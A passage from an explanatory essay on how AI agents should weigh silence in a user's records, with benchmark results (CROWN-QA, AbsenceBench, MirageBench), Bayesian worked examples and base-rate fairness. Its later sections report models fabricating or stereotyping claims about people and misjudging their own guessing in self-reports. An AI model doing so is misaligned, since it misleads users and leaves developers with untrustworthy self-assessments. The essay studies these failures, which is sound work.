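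The same care applies when an agent assumes that nothing has changed, which Brachman and Levesque list separately as *inertia*. Assuming that Maya still lives at the same address is safer than assuming that she still owns a car would be, because a move would probably show up in her deliveries and bills, while a private sale might not show up at all.

### How well language models judge coverage

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell a justified "no" from an "unknown". Every question asks about something that does not appear in the evidence, so the model only has to decide what the absence means.

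Their rule has two parts. Let S(q) be the scope of the question, meaning everything it asks about, and S(E) the scope that the evidence covers. The correct answer is "no" only if

- the evidence establishes that it is complete for S(E), and
- S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that the evidence's scope contains the whole scope of the question.

A missing entry means "no" only if the record is complete and covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the official index of all papers doesn't list one, the answer is no. If the index is complete for the main track but leaves out the others, and it doesn't list one, the answer is unknown. The answer is also unknown if no such title appears in the top 20 results of a keyword search, which is how an agent often sees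 its principal's mail.

The larger part of the benchmark consists of 5,000 synthetic examples in 2,500 pairs. The two examples in a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, and differ only in how they describe the list's coverage. In one pair, three invented paper titles come either from the "master index" of a conference's proceedings or from its "highlights digest". The correct answer is "no" with the master index and "unknown" with the digest. A model that always gives the same one of these answers gets half the examples right, but never both examples in a pair.

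In half the pairs, the weaker member is partial or doesn't specify its coverage. In the other half, it is complete but for the wrong scope, like the main-track index. The wording also varies. Some examples state outright that a list is complete, some paraphrase this, some leave it to be inferred from the type of source, and some mention a complete source without showing that the displayed facts come from it.

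Min and colleagues tested three models with seven prompts and counted two kinds of error. *Over-closure* is answering "no" when the record doesn't cover the question, and *under-closure* is answering "unknown" when it does. The table gives both error rates, over-closure first, for five of the prompts.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
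| States the rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, with "unknown" when unsure | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |

With the plain prompt, all three models made more over-closure errors than under-closure errors, perhaps partly because the prompt included no explanation of the two labels. Stating the rule helped, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more. With both, the models got 68.1% to 79.8% of pairs entirely right, compared with 23.2% to 47.6% with the plain prompt.

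But hardly any of the improvement was on records that left their coverage implicit. The models with the rule and step-by-step reasoning got at least 94.9% of pairs right when a list was described as complete or partial, in those words or a paraphrase, but at most 15.1% when they had to infer this from the type of source.

The models erred mainly on partial records. With the plain prompt, the rule, the rule plus step-by-step reasoning, or a structured form, they recognised implicitly complete records 82.4% to 100% of the time, but implicitly partial ones at most 27.9% of the time. Gemma often scored zero on the partial ones. One phrase for a partial source was "activity feed", which fairly describes a mailbox or a card's list of payments. With the same prompts, the models judged activity feeds correctly at most 26.9% of the time.

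Asking Qwen to check its own answer raised its score on the implicitly partial records to 57.7%, but it then recognised only 53.8% of the complete ones, so it did little better than chance on both. The same instruction had the opposite effect on Gemma, increasing over-closure. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when unsure reduced over-closure but increased under-closure in all three.

The structured form helps explain this pattern. On it, a model wrote down the scope of the question, then the coverage of the evidence, and then its verdict. In 72.0% of Gemma's wrong answers, the first mistake was in the coverage field, which was also the most common place for the other two models to go wrong first. This suggests that the models often misread what kind of record they have, although a written form doesn't reveal what happens inside a model. A warning to be careful can't correct this misreading,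 because it makes a model less likely to say "no" overall, including when "no" is right.

The second part of CROWN-QA has 1,599 examples in 533 sets, drawn from real conference proceedings and drug labels. Each set pairs one question with three versions of the evidence, one complete, one complete only for a narrower scope, and one partial. On the proceedings, Haiku with the rule and step-by-step reasoning was right on every complete index and 98.1% of the narrower ones, but on only 27.8% of the partial lists. Qwen, given only the rule, answered "unknown" every time, even when it had the full index.

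These are small models. Qwen and Gemma have about 9 and 12 billion parameters, and Haiku belongs to Anthropic's cheaper line. Min and colleagues tested none of the far more capable models that lead the field in late 2026, so the error rates probably overstate the problem for an assistant that runs on one of those. But a developer whose software screens thousands of emails per user has good reason to use a small, cheap model for that job, and a stronger model that receives the small model's summary may be unable to detect what was left out.

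An earlier benchmark suggests that models notice missing information better when the gaps are marked. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers missing, and asked them to list what was gone. The best scored 71.2% on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and invented ones. Three of the models did far better at spotting inserted lines. Fu and colleagues suspected that a model's attention mechanism, which links related parts of a text, has nothing to link to where text is missing. When they put a placeholder wherever something was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Newer models have since replaced all 14, so the scores are out of date.

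The drug labels in CROWN-QA support the same remedy. Their partial version includes a sentence stating that it does not contain all the information needed to use the drug. With step-by-step reasoning or the structured form, the three models answered 85% to 100% of these cases correctly. Software that passes a principal's mail to a model could add a similar one-line notice, such as "showing 20 of 143 results" or "this mailbox begins in December 2024", so that the model doesn't have to guess whether the record is complete.

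An agent working from a personal record has a harder task than the models in AbsenceBench, which could compare the damaged copy with the original. Nobody has a complete version of Maya's mailbox, so the agent has to list for itself what ought to be there.

### A coverage check for a personal record

The agent should begin by writing down the question in full, including the period it covers, and then list the traces that a "yes" would leave. For a car these include insurance, registration, servicing, fuel and parking. For each one, the agent asks where the trace would have gone and whether it can read that place. Seven gaps deserve a check every time:

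| Gap | What it can hide | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| A second mailbox | Accounts the principal opened with an old or work address | Forwarded mail, or messages copied to another address of theirs |
| A partner who holds the account | A shared car, household insurance, energy bills | Regular transfers to one person, or "have you paid the insurance?" |
| Paper post | Bank statements, council letters, pensions | No emails from a service that the principal certainly uses |
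| Cash | Second-hand purchases, small repairs | Regular withdrawals, or too few card payments for a normal month |
| Deleted mail | Receipts and notices that the principal clears away after reading | Replies to messages that are no longer there |
| A limit on search results | Any match beyond the limit | A suspiciously round number of results |
| History that starts too late | Single events, such as opening an account | The date of the oldest item |

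Whether a gap matters depends on the question. Paying cash could explain why the records show no bicycle purchase, but it would hardly explain the absence of a mortgage. If the records begin after the principal bought a car, they will lack the purchase but should still show this year's insurance. The limit on search results is the easiest gap to close, since the agent can request the next page or search a shorter period. It should do this before drawing any conclusion, because the results left out may also include a second matching record.

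The agent can test its coverage by searching for something it already knows exists. If Maya has mentioned her broadband provider, her agent can search her mailbox for the provider's bills. If it finds them, household bills probably reach that mailbox. If it finds none, it can infer very little from the absence of car insurance bills, because its search has just missed a bill that must exist. This test works best when the known fact resembles the unknown one. When the agent is checking for a bank account, a known account at another bank is a better test than a streaming subscription.

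Several missing traces can have a single cause, so counting each one separately can overstate the evidence. If Maya's partner looks after the car, the insurance, registration and garage bills will all go to the partner, and the absence of all three from Maya's records shows hardly more than the absence of one. Silence is more informative when the missing traces would have come by different routes, such as an insurer's email, a payment at a petrol station and a calendar entry for a service.

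An agent should conclude no more than its records cover. It may be certain that there were "no car-related payments on this card in 24 months" without being certain that "Maya has no car." If the agent stores only the second statement, later readers can't tell how much evidence supports it.

### The parking permit

In case A, Maya asks her agent to renew the parking permit for her car, but the agent finds no trace of a car in 24 months of records. That period is long enough for the absence to count as evidence, because a car owner would normally have renewed an insurance policy at least once and bought fuel or charged the car many times.

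The agent can't see cash, other cards, paper post or mail to anyone Maya lives with, and the payments and paperwork for a car commonly go through these. A partner could hold the policy and pay the garage, or an employer could provide the car and a fuel card. Either arrangement would explain all the missing records. Under the rule in CROWN-QA, the evidence doesn't contain the scope of the question, so whether Maya has a car is unknown.

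Some details would make the silence stronger evidence. The electricity bills at Alder Street are in Maya's name, so she handles at least some household paperwork herself. If the record also showed that she lives alone and uses the one card for nearly everything, most of the innocent explanations for the silence would no longer apply. The agent should also look for the old permit, since people renew things they already have. A confirmation from the council last year would be direct evidence of a permit and good evidence of a car, and a search for "permit" might find it even if a search for "car" had found nothing.

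Without such details, the silence is a reason for some doubt, but it doesn't justify telling Maya that she has no car, especially since she has just mentioned one.

### The locked account

According to an email in case B, Maya's account at a named bank is locked, but nothing else in the record indicates that she has an account there. The agent must judge whether she has one and whether the bank sent the email, and the record's silence affects each judgment differently.

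The mailbox is again an incomplete record of whether she has an account. She may have opened one years ago with another address, or she may receive her statements on paper. Some banks send almost everything through their own app. The agent can check whether the bank that issued her payment card writes to this mailbox. If it does, at least some bank mail arrives there, but another bank might still have a different address for her.

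The silence is much stronger evidence about who sent the email, because a genuine email would rule out most of these explanations. If the bank sent it, the bank has this address and uses it, so it would probably have written in the past 24 months about a statement, a change in terms or a new card. An old address or a preference for paper can't easily explain why the first message in two years is an urgent one about a locked account.

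A few explanations for the missing bank mail remain. Maya may delete it, which the agent can check by looking for older notices from her card's issuer. The account may be new, though then there should be a welcome message. It may have been inactive for so long that the bank had no reason to send anything. Or the search may have stopped at its limit, in which case the agent should search again using the bank's name and its known web domains.

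If none of these holds up, the agent can conclude from the record that the email is probably fake, but not that Maya has no account at the bank. A criminal who writes to thousands of addresses will reach some real customers by chance.

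## Putting a probability on an inference from silence

So far Maya's agent has some doubt about the car and thinks the email about a locked account is probably fake, but it hasn't put a number on either. To weigh its doubt about the car against what Maya says, it needs to know roughly how large that doubt is. Probability theory supplies the arithmetic, but somebody has to estimate most of the inputs. The figures for Maya below are illustrative, and the last part of this section checks only one of them against official statistics.

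### The update in odds form

Before it reads anything of Maya's, the agent starts from the *base rate*, the share of comparable people for whom the fact is true. It then estimates how probable the silence in her record would be if the fact were true, and how probable if it were false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second.

Let H stand for "Maya has a car" and S for the silence, and let P(H | S) mean the probability of H given S. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possibility after the search:

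P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / P(S)

P(not H | S) = P(S | not H) × P(not H) / P(S)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(S), which is awkward to estimate, and leaves

P(H | S) / P(not H | S) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(S | H) / P(S | not H)]

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 become 3/4, or 75%. Of the two arguments that Konolige kept apart, "Hardly anyone banks there" goes into the base rate and "I would know if she did" goes into the likelihood ratio.

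A likelihood ratio of exactly 1 leaves the probability unchanged. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, illustrate this with Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth, so astronomers would find nothing whether or not it was there. Maya's mailbox also gives no evidence about whether she likes plums.

When the ratio is not 1, a short argument in Stephens (2011), *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows whether it is above or below 1. If a trace is more probable when the fact is true than when it is false, then the lack of that trace is less probable when the fact is true than when it is false. The ratio for silence is therefore below 1, so silence lowers the probability of the fact unless that probability is already 0 or 1. The slogan about absence of evidence, which Pedersen and Kallestrup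 reject where coverage is good, therefore also fails where coverage is poor, as long as there is some coverage.

The argument holds only if the person really searched and takes account of everything else they know. In Stephens's example, a friend staying at a cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, so clean snow is no longer evidence against a bear. Stephens also notes that the argument doesn't determine how far the probability should fall, which depends on the numbers.

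### Maya's car

Suppose that 55% of people comparable to Maya own a car, and that the probability that a person's record shows no trace of a car is 0.05 for owners and 0.9 for non-owners. The second figure is below 1 because people without cars still get an occasional insurance quote or rental receipt.

Out of 1,000 such people, 550 have a car, and on average 27.5 of those have silent records. Of the 450 without a car, 405 have silent records. Maya's record is silent, so the chance that she has a car is 27.5 in 432.5, or 6.4%. The odds form gives odds of 1.22 × 0.056 = 0.068, which is the same probability.

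That looks close to a "no", but it assumes that car mail would reach this mailbox, and the coverage check gave several reasons why it might not. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all of it goes elsewhere, for instance to a partner. An owner's record would then look like a non-owner's, and be silent with probability 0.9. The overall probability of silence for an owner becomes

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305

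and the chance that Maya has a car comes out at 29%. A moderate doubt about coverage has raised the answer more than fourfold.

Maya also wrote "my car", which the agent can treat as one more observation. In a given month, perhaps one car owner in 20 would send an assistant a request like hers. A few people without a car might do so too, because they have forgotten that the permit belonged to a car they sold, or because they call a flatmate's car their own. If one non-owner in 10,000 does this, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500, which raises the probability that Maya has a car from the lower figure of 6.4% to 97%.

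Nobody has measured that 500, but any ratio above about 15 would make a car more likely than not, even if the agent gave the silence its full weight.

### The locked account

For the bank account in case B, suppose that 4% of people comparable to Maya are customers of the named bank. A customer's record would show no sign of the bank with probability 0.15, which allows for paper statements and old email addresses. For a non-customer, the probability would be 0.97. Since Maya's record shows no sign of the bank, the chance that she has an account there is 0.6% before the agent considers the email about the locked account.

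Suppose that in a year 2% of people, customers or not, receive a fake message of this kind naming this bank, and 3% of customers receive a genuine one. About 5% of customers and 2% of everyone else would then see such an email, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. This raises the chance that the principal has an account from 0.6% to only 1.6%, and the chance that the bank sent the email is about 1%.

Even 2.5 is probably too high. Multiplying ratios is valid only if each one accounts for the evidence already used. A bank that has sent nothing to this mailbox in two years would probably send a genuine warning somewhere else too, so the correct ratio, given the silence, is closer to 1.

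The result depends heavily on the base rate. For a large bank that 30% of comparable people use, the same silence and the same email would leave a 14% chance that the principal has an account. An agent that had learned from small banks to dismiss these emails would be wrong for about one in seven such principals.

The two cases differ in how closely each message depends on the truth. Maya would hardly ever write "my car" if she didn't have one, whereas a criminal sends the same email to customers and non-customers. A principal's own statement therefore usually outweighs silence, and a stranger's usually doesn't. But Maya might name the wrong bank, and a sentence quoted in a forwarded email is not her statement just because her name is on the email. A stranger's message that listed transactions matching her record could also easily have a ratio above 155, the level needed to make an account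 more likely than not.

### What more time adds

Silence is weak evidence against a fact after a weekend and stronger evidence after two years. The simplest model assumes that, if the fact is true, traces arrive at random at a steady average rate r. If a period of length t is divided into n short intervals, each has probability rt/n of containing a trace. The chance that all are empty is (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals get shorter.

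If a car leaves a trace every four months on average, r is 0.25 a month. The probability that an owner's record contains no trace is then 0.47 after three months and 0.05 after 12 months, the figure used for Maya above.

Some traces arrive on a schedule rather than at random. If the agent doesn't know when an insurance policy began, there is a three-in-four chance that its annual renewal won't have arrived after three months. After a full year it should certainly have arrived, so silence is then strong evidence that there is no policy. The random model would understate that evidence.

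Maya's record covers 24 months, not 12. Taken literally, the formula gives a 0.0025 probability that a car owner's mail would be silent for that long, which would cut the chance that she owns a car from 6.4% to 0.3%. But a longer record doesn't help if the car mail goes to someone else. With a 30% chance of that, the second year of silence lowers the probability only from 29% to 27%, and no number of further years would take it below 26%. An agent in that position should stop reading old mail and find out where the car mail would go.

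The formula also assumes that the agent knows the rate. In *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, Zhao (2026) considers a learner who doesn't know it. A child who never hears a certain phrase has to decide whether the grammar forbids it or people had no occasion to use it. If a permitted phrase has a known 20% chance of turning up on each occasion, the probability of 16 misses in a row is 0.8^16, or 0.028. If the learner knows only that the rate averages 20% across settings, and all 16 misses come from one setting, the probability is 0.234. The phrase could be forbidden or it could be rare in that setting, and each further miss makes the second explanation more plausible as well as the first.

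Evidence from silence grows in proportion to the number of misses when the rate is known, but only with the logarithm of that number when the rate is uncertain and persists. Spreading the 16 misses over 16 settings with unrelated rates brings the probability back to 0.028. If those settings share an uncertain average rate, the probability is 0.200, compared with 0.379 for a single setting under the same assumptions. This suggests that silence from several unrelated senders gives an agent stronger evidence than many extra months of silence from one.

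### Opportunity and selection

Zhao also writes the probability of an observation as a product, q × r. *Opportunity*, q, is the chance that an occasion for the phrase arises. *Selection*, r (not the rate r above), is the chance that a speaker who has the occasion picks that phrase. In a mailbox, opportunity is the chance that the bank has a reason to write to Maya, and selection is the chance that it then emails this address instead of sending a letter or a notice in its app.

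Counting missing emails can't separate opportunity from selection, because the count depends only on their product. An opportunity of 0.35 with a selection of 0.60 gives 0.21, as does an opportunity of 0.70 with a selection of 0.30. Low opportunity and low selection call for different responses, however. If the account is dormant, the agent might wait for the annual statement, but if the bank writes on paper, waiting for an email is useless.

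Recording the opportunities separately solves this. In Zhao's simulations, the average error in the selection estimate was 0.121 with 32 occasions and 0.029 with 512. Maya's agent can get a little data of this kind from its check on the bank that issued her payment card. The card has been in use for 24 months, so the bank should have issued about 24 statements, and the share of them that left a notice in the mailbox is a rough estimate of selection.

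Related traces can greatly change the weight of a silence. In one of Zhao's calculations, a learner starts out 80% sure that a phrase is permitted and then fails to observe it 16 times, four times in each of four settings. If 12 earlier observations of comparable phrases had also been negative, the learner remains 69.5% sure. If three of the 12 had been positive, it is 26.5% sure, and if six had been, it is 4.0% sure. These figures come from a model with assumed starting beliefs, not from measurements, but they illustrate the advice to search first for something the agent knows exists.

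Under this model, silence can also make the initially more likely of two facts the less likely one. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that someone has a car and 60% sure that they have a bicycle, and that in any month a car would leave a trace with probability 0.30 and a bicycle with probability 0.04. After six months without a trace of either, the agent should be only 51% sure of the car but 54% sure of the bicycle, because a car would have been more likely to leave a trace by then.

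### Channels that fail together

Simple arithmetic shows how far an agent overstates its case when it counts linked traces separately. Suppose it looks for mail from the insurer, the garage and the registration office, with the same 30% chance that all of it goes to Maya's partner. If it doesn't, each of the three still has a 0.2 chance of being silent. Looked at separately, each is silent for an owner with probability

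0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

The partner gets either all the mail or none of it, so the probability of seeing none of the three traces if Maya owns a car is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³, or 0.306. Multiplying the three separate probabilities gives 0.085, which is too low because it treats them as independent. If we ignore the stray car mail that non-owners receive, the correct figure implies a 27% chance that Maya owns a car, compared with 9% from multiplying. With ten kinds of trace, the correct figure would still be 0.30, while multiplying would give 0.0003.

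Investigators met the same problem after Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Each of its two flight recorders carried a beacon that should have signaled underwater. Crews on two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues later had to decide how strongly this silence suggested that the wreckage was outside the area the ships had covered (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014).

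From earlier crashes, Stone and colleagues estimated a 0.8 chance that a beacon survived, and they assumed that a ship within range would hear a working one with probability 0.9. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships would have heard at least one with probability 0.92. If the crash destroyed both or neither, that probability was 0.72. The team gave the second case three times the weight of the first and used the weighted average, 0.77.

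Neither beacon seems to have worked. The wreck lay inside the area that the ships had covered, so even the cautious 0.77 had lowered the probability of the right place. Because they doubted the beacons, Stone and colleagues had drawn a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck was in one of its high-probability areas. A new search found it within a week, in April 2011. Welsh (2014) pointed out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that searchers who had treated the covered area as ruled out would not have found it.

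In a reply to Welsh, Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, wrote that a single joint distribution, covering both the wreck's location and the state of the beacons, would have been better than two maps. The search would then have updated both beliefs at once. Maya's agent can do this for her car:

| Possibility | Before the search | After the silence | After "my car" |
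|---|---|---|---|
| Car, and its mail reaches this mailbox | 38.5% | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| Car, and its mail goes elsewhere | 16.5% | 25.9% | 88.1% |
| No car | 45.0% | 70.7% | 0.5% |

Maya's two words settle the question of the car. They also show that her mailbox is probably a poor place to look for anything about it, a possibility the agent had initially given only a 30% chance. If she asks next month whether her car insurance has lapsed, the agent should treat finding no policy in the mailbox as only weak evidence that it has.

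### How people weigh an absence

Since the probabilities in these calculations often come from somebody's judgment, it matters whether people judge absences well. Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, ran two experiments on how people learn from things that fail to occur. An event that hasn't occurred may still be possible, or it may never occur. The experiments varied how strongly participants should have expected the absence. A Bayesian reasoner should give little weight to an absence that was likely anyway and treat an improbable one as a sign of a pattern. The participants' judgments fitted a simple Bayesian model.

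Young and colleagues got a similar result for silence in conversation. They had 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax reform had worked. Readers drew stronger conclusions from the silence when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member with no role in finance. They also drew stronger conclusions when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than on the street. A probability model that used the starting beliefs of a separate group accounted for 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight versions of the story.

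People do much worse when an absence points one way and something they can see points the other. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, showed 126 students a card from one of two decks, along with the frequency of each letter in each deck. The letters on the card favoured one deck, and the letters missing from it favoured the other. Across three studies, participants chose the right answer 60% to 68% of the time when the letters on the card pointed to it, but only about a quarter to a third of the time when the missing letters did, which is no better than picking at random from the three options. Giving them the frequencies of the missing letters directly did not fix this.

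The experiments are compatible if people reason sensibly about an absence once they notice it, but seldom notice one without prompting. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) describes the same difficulty with data. For example, a product review that never mentions price is informative only to a reader who knows that reviews usually do. Case B resembles the card problem, with a vivid email on one side and two years of silence on the other. Maya will probably give the email more weight than it deserves. An agent that has written down what a real customer's mailbox would contain should be better able to avoid that mistake.

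### Whose base rate?

The 55% used for Maya's car would be far too low by the national rate of vehicle ownership, but it is above New York City's rate. *1 in 10 Americans rarely or never drive a car* (Schaeffer, 2024) reports Census Bureau estimates that 92% of American households had a vehicle in 2023. But 30% of households in New York state have none, and in New York City only 46.1% had one in 2021, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Cost of transportation in NYC soaring because of cars* (2024).

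British figures vary just as much. The Independent's *Minority of households in flats have access to a car or van* reports that 77% of households in England and Wales had a car or van at the 2021 census, but only 49% of those in flats did. In London, 23% of households in Havering and 65% in Islington had neither, according to Centre for London's *Our response to census car usage data* (2023). Maya lives in a flat, so 55% is reasonable for her, if slightly high.

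The next table repeats the calculation for case A, changing only the base rate. The last column counts the silence at full weight and then adds Maya's words.

| Comparable households | Base rate | After silence, if car mail reaches the mailbox | After silence, with a 30% chance that it goes elsewhere | After full-weight silence and "my car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 92% | 39% | 80% | Over 99% |
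| England and Wales | 77% | 16% | 53% | 99% |
| Figure used for Maya | 55% | 6.4% | 29% | 97% |
| Flats in England and Wales | 49% | 5.1% | 25% | 96% |
| New York City | 46.1% | 4.5% | 22% | 96% |
| Islington | 35% | 2.9% | 15% | 94% |

The choice of comparison group can change the estimate from 15% to 80% before Maya says anything, but it has little effect once she has said "my car".

All of these figures are for households, and a household's car may belong to someone else in it. In England, according to the National Travel Survey (*NTS 2024*), about 32% of adults in the lowest-income fifth of households had no access to a car, and 41% were the main driver of one. The remaining 27% or so lived in a household with a car but weren't its main driver or didn't drive it at all. A household rate is suitable for estimating whether a car might be parked outside, but the main-driver rate is a closer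 fit for an inference about "Maya's car".

A narrower group is usually more like Maya, but there is less data on it, and using it can lead the agent to count the same evidence twice. If the agent compared her with people who never buy fuel and then lowered the odds again because she never buys fuel, it would be using one fact to set both the base rate and the likelihood ratio.

The harder problem is deciding which of her characteristics the agent should use at all. In the survey that Schaeffer describes, 21% of Black adults and 7% of White adults in the United States seldom or never drive. If an agent used 79% and 93% as its base rates for having a car, then from two identical mailboxes with no sign of a car, it would put the chance of having one at 17% for a Black principal and 42% for a White one. If it questioned requests whenever the chance was below 25%, only the Black principal would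 have to explain themselves.

The statistics behind this are a poor basis for treating the two differently, though they may be accurate. A car's usefulness depends on parking and public transport rather than race, and the agent can judge both from an address it already has. The same survey found that 18% of adults in urban areas seldom or never drive, compared with 7% in suburbs, and 19% in lower-income households, compared with 3% in upper-income ones. Some of the racial gap probably reflects these differences, though the published figures don't show how much. The gap is also weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, and one search for last year's permit could easily provide stronger evidence.

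*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from social psychology, in which stereotyping means applying a group's typical traits to individuals regardless of the evidence about them. By that definition, an agent that abandons a base rate when Maya mentions her car is not stereotyping her. But the definition is too narrow, because the agent in the racial example would also give way to evidence, even though it would demand that evidence from only one of the two people.

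Zhong and colleagues found that language models given a person's demographic profile tend to treat that person as typical of the group. They asked seven models to answer 55 questions about values as 1,000 real survey respondents would, and counted how often a model's answers were closer to the centre of the respondent's group than the respondent's own answers were. The comparable rate among people is about 50%. It was 80.8% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. Both models matched individuals' answers slightly better with the profile than without it.

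A good forecaster would show some of that pull too. When only age, education and region are known, the best single guess about someone is near the middle of their group. The harm comes when the agent drops the uncertainty and records "55% of people like her have a car" as "has a car". Moving answers away from the stereotype does not necessarily bring them closer to the person. Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced GPT-5.1's rate to 32.4%, but its answers also matched individuals' answers less well than they had with no information at all.

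Developers also can't safely give a model someone's demographic details and trust it to use them only where they matter. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested this with models that take spoken input. Models that adapted more to a speaker's gender when asked also tended to behave more stereotypically when gender was irrelevant and nobody had asked them to adapt. Stating the speaker's demographics explicitly increased both the adaptation and the stereotyping. For a question like Maya's permit, a developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software look up the base rate for the district and housing type and pass the model only that number.

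## How often inferred profiles are wrong, and how to keep them correctable

A model can fill a profile with guesses even if it never sees anyone's demographic details. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about an invented person and found that, on average, 41.6% of the claims the models then wrote about that person went beyond those facts. They call this *over-inference*, which means asserting something about a person that the evidence doesn't support, whether or not it is true.

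### Three facts and six tasks

The MirageBench benchmark contains 150 invented people. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, city, pets and living situation, but the models see only three sentences in the person's own words. One of them, Alex, is a software engineer at a Seattle startup who went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a coffee. A third of the people fit common stereotypes, a third defy them, and the rest do neither. One who defies them is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds.

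Each model did six tasks for each person. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the answers into 143,616 claims and sorted them into four classes. *Grounded* claims restate one of the three facts. *Reasonable* claims go one common-sense step further, such as guessing that someone who was watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl. *Stereotype* claims rely on what people expect of a group, for example that a software engineer's apartment is modern and functional. *Fabricated* claims have no basis. The over-inference rate is the share of claims that are either stereotype or fabricated.

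| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the person's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses them most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
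| Choose a $100 birthday present | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 59% for the home description, slightly higher than the figure in its detailed results. Rates by model ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. That range is narrow for models of such different ability, so a developer can't expect to solve the problem by switching to a better one.

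These rates overstate how much an assistant would guess in everyday work. The prompts asked for specific, personalised descriptions of a home the models had no information about. The judge also counted details that the task implied as fabricated, such as an itinerary's mention that the user was planning a weekend trip, even though the user had just asked for an itinerary. Sun and colleagues accept that their figures are an upper bound for tasks like this. Choosing a present is closer to what assistants normally do, because it can start from interests the person has mentioned, but more than a quarter of the claims in that task still had no support.

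The judge may have been slightly lenient in other respects. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. In 14 of the 20 disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the annotator thought was unsupported. If the same pattern held across the whole set, the average over-inference rate would be about 45%.

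### Unsupported claims can be true

The judge classified each claim using only the three facts, so a model's correct guess that Alex was an introvert could still count as over-inference. Evidence can also support a false conclusion, as the receipt for the brother's heavy metal tickets did.

MirageBench therefore doesn't show how often the models were wrong about people. The judge compared each claim with the full profile, but Sun and colleagues don't report what share of the claims in the six tasks contradicted it. The nearest figure comes from a separate test in which the models were asked directly to list what they could infer. The judge marked 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims as incorrect. But the lists could include facts that the person had stated, which are easy to get right, and a 15-item profile can't confirm or rule out that somebody's home has warm lighting, for example. The share of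 false claims in the six tasks could be considerably higher.

The breakdown by type of person also shows why an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. All 12 models over-inferred more about people who fit stereotypes (44.8% of claims on average) than about people who defy them (37.0%). A stereotyped guess is most likely to be true of somebody who fits the stereotype, so the models guessed more about the people they were probably more often right about. Perhaps a surprising fact, such as the kindergarten teacher's weightlifting, made them more careful about inferring other things. Still, 7.6% of their claims about people who defy stereotypes relied on stereotypes, and many of those were presumably false.

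An unsupported guess causes trouble for an agent even when it is true. If Maya's agent assumed that she has a car because most people do, it would probably be right. But it couldn't tell her why it thought so, and it would have no bill or invoice to watch for signs that she had sold the car.

### Asking a model to check itself

A developer might have the model review its own claims before saving them. Sun and colleagues tried this by asking each of the 12 models to sort its claims into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but the judge found a higher share in its claims than in any other model's. Kimi-K2.5 classed the highest share of its claims as over-inference, 58.2%, while the judge found 43.1%.

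Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the self-reported rate of guessing and the judge's rate was −0.60, so a developer who chose the model that reported the least guessing would tend to get one that guessed more than most. This result is uncertain because there are only 12 models, several of them from the same companies, and the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. But even if the true correlation were zero, self-reports would not help developers choose between models.

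This is probably because some models label their claims more strictly than others. Self-reports therefore can't be compared across models, but they can still help identify which of a single model's answers contain the most over-inference. Sun and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a random answer from the half with more over-inference as worse than a random answer from the other half. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and eight reached at least 0.75.

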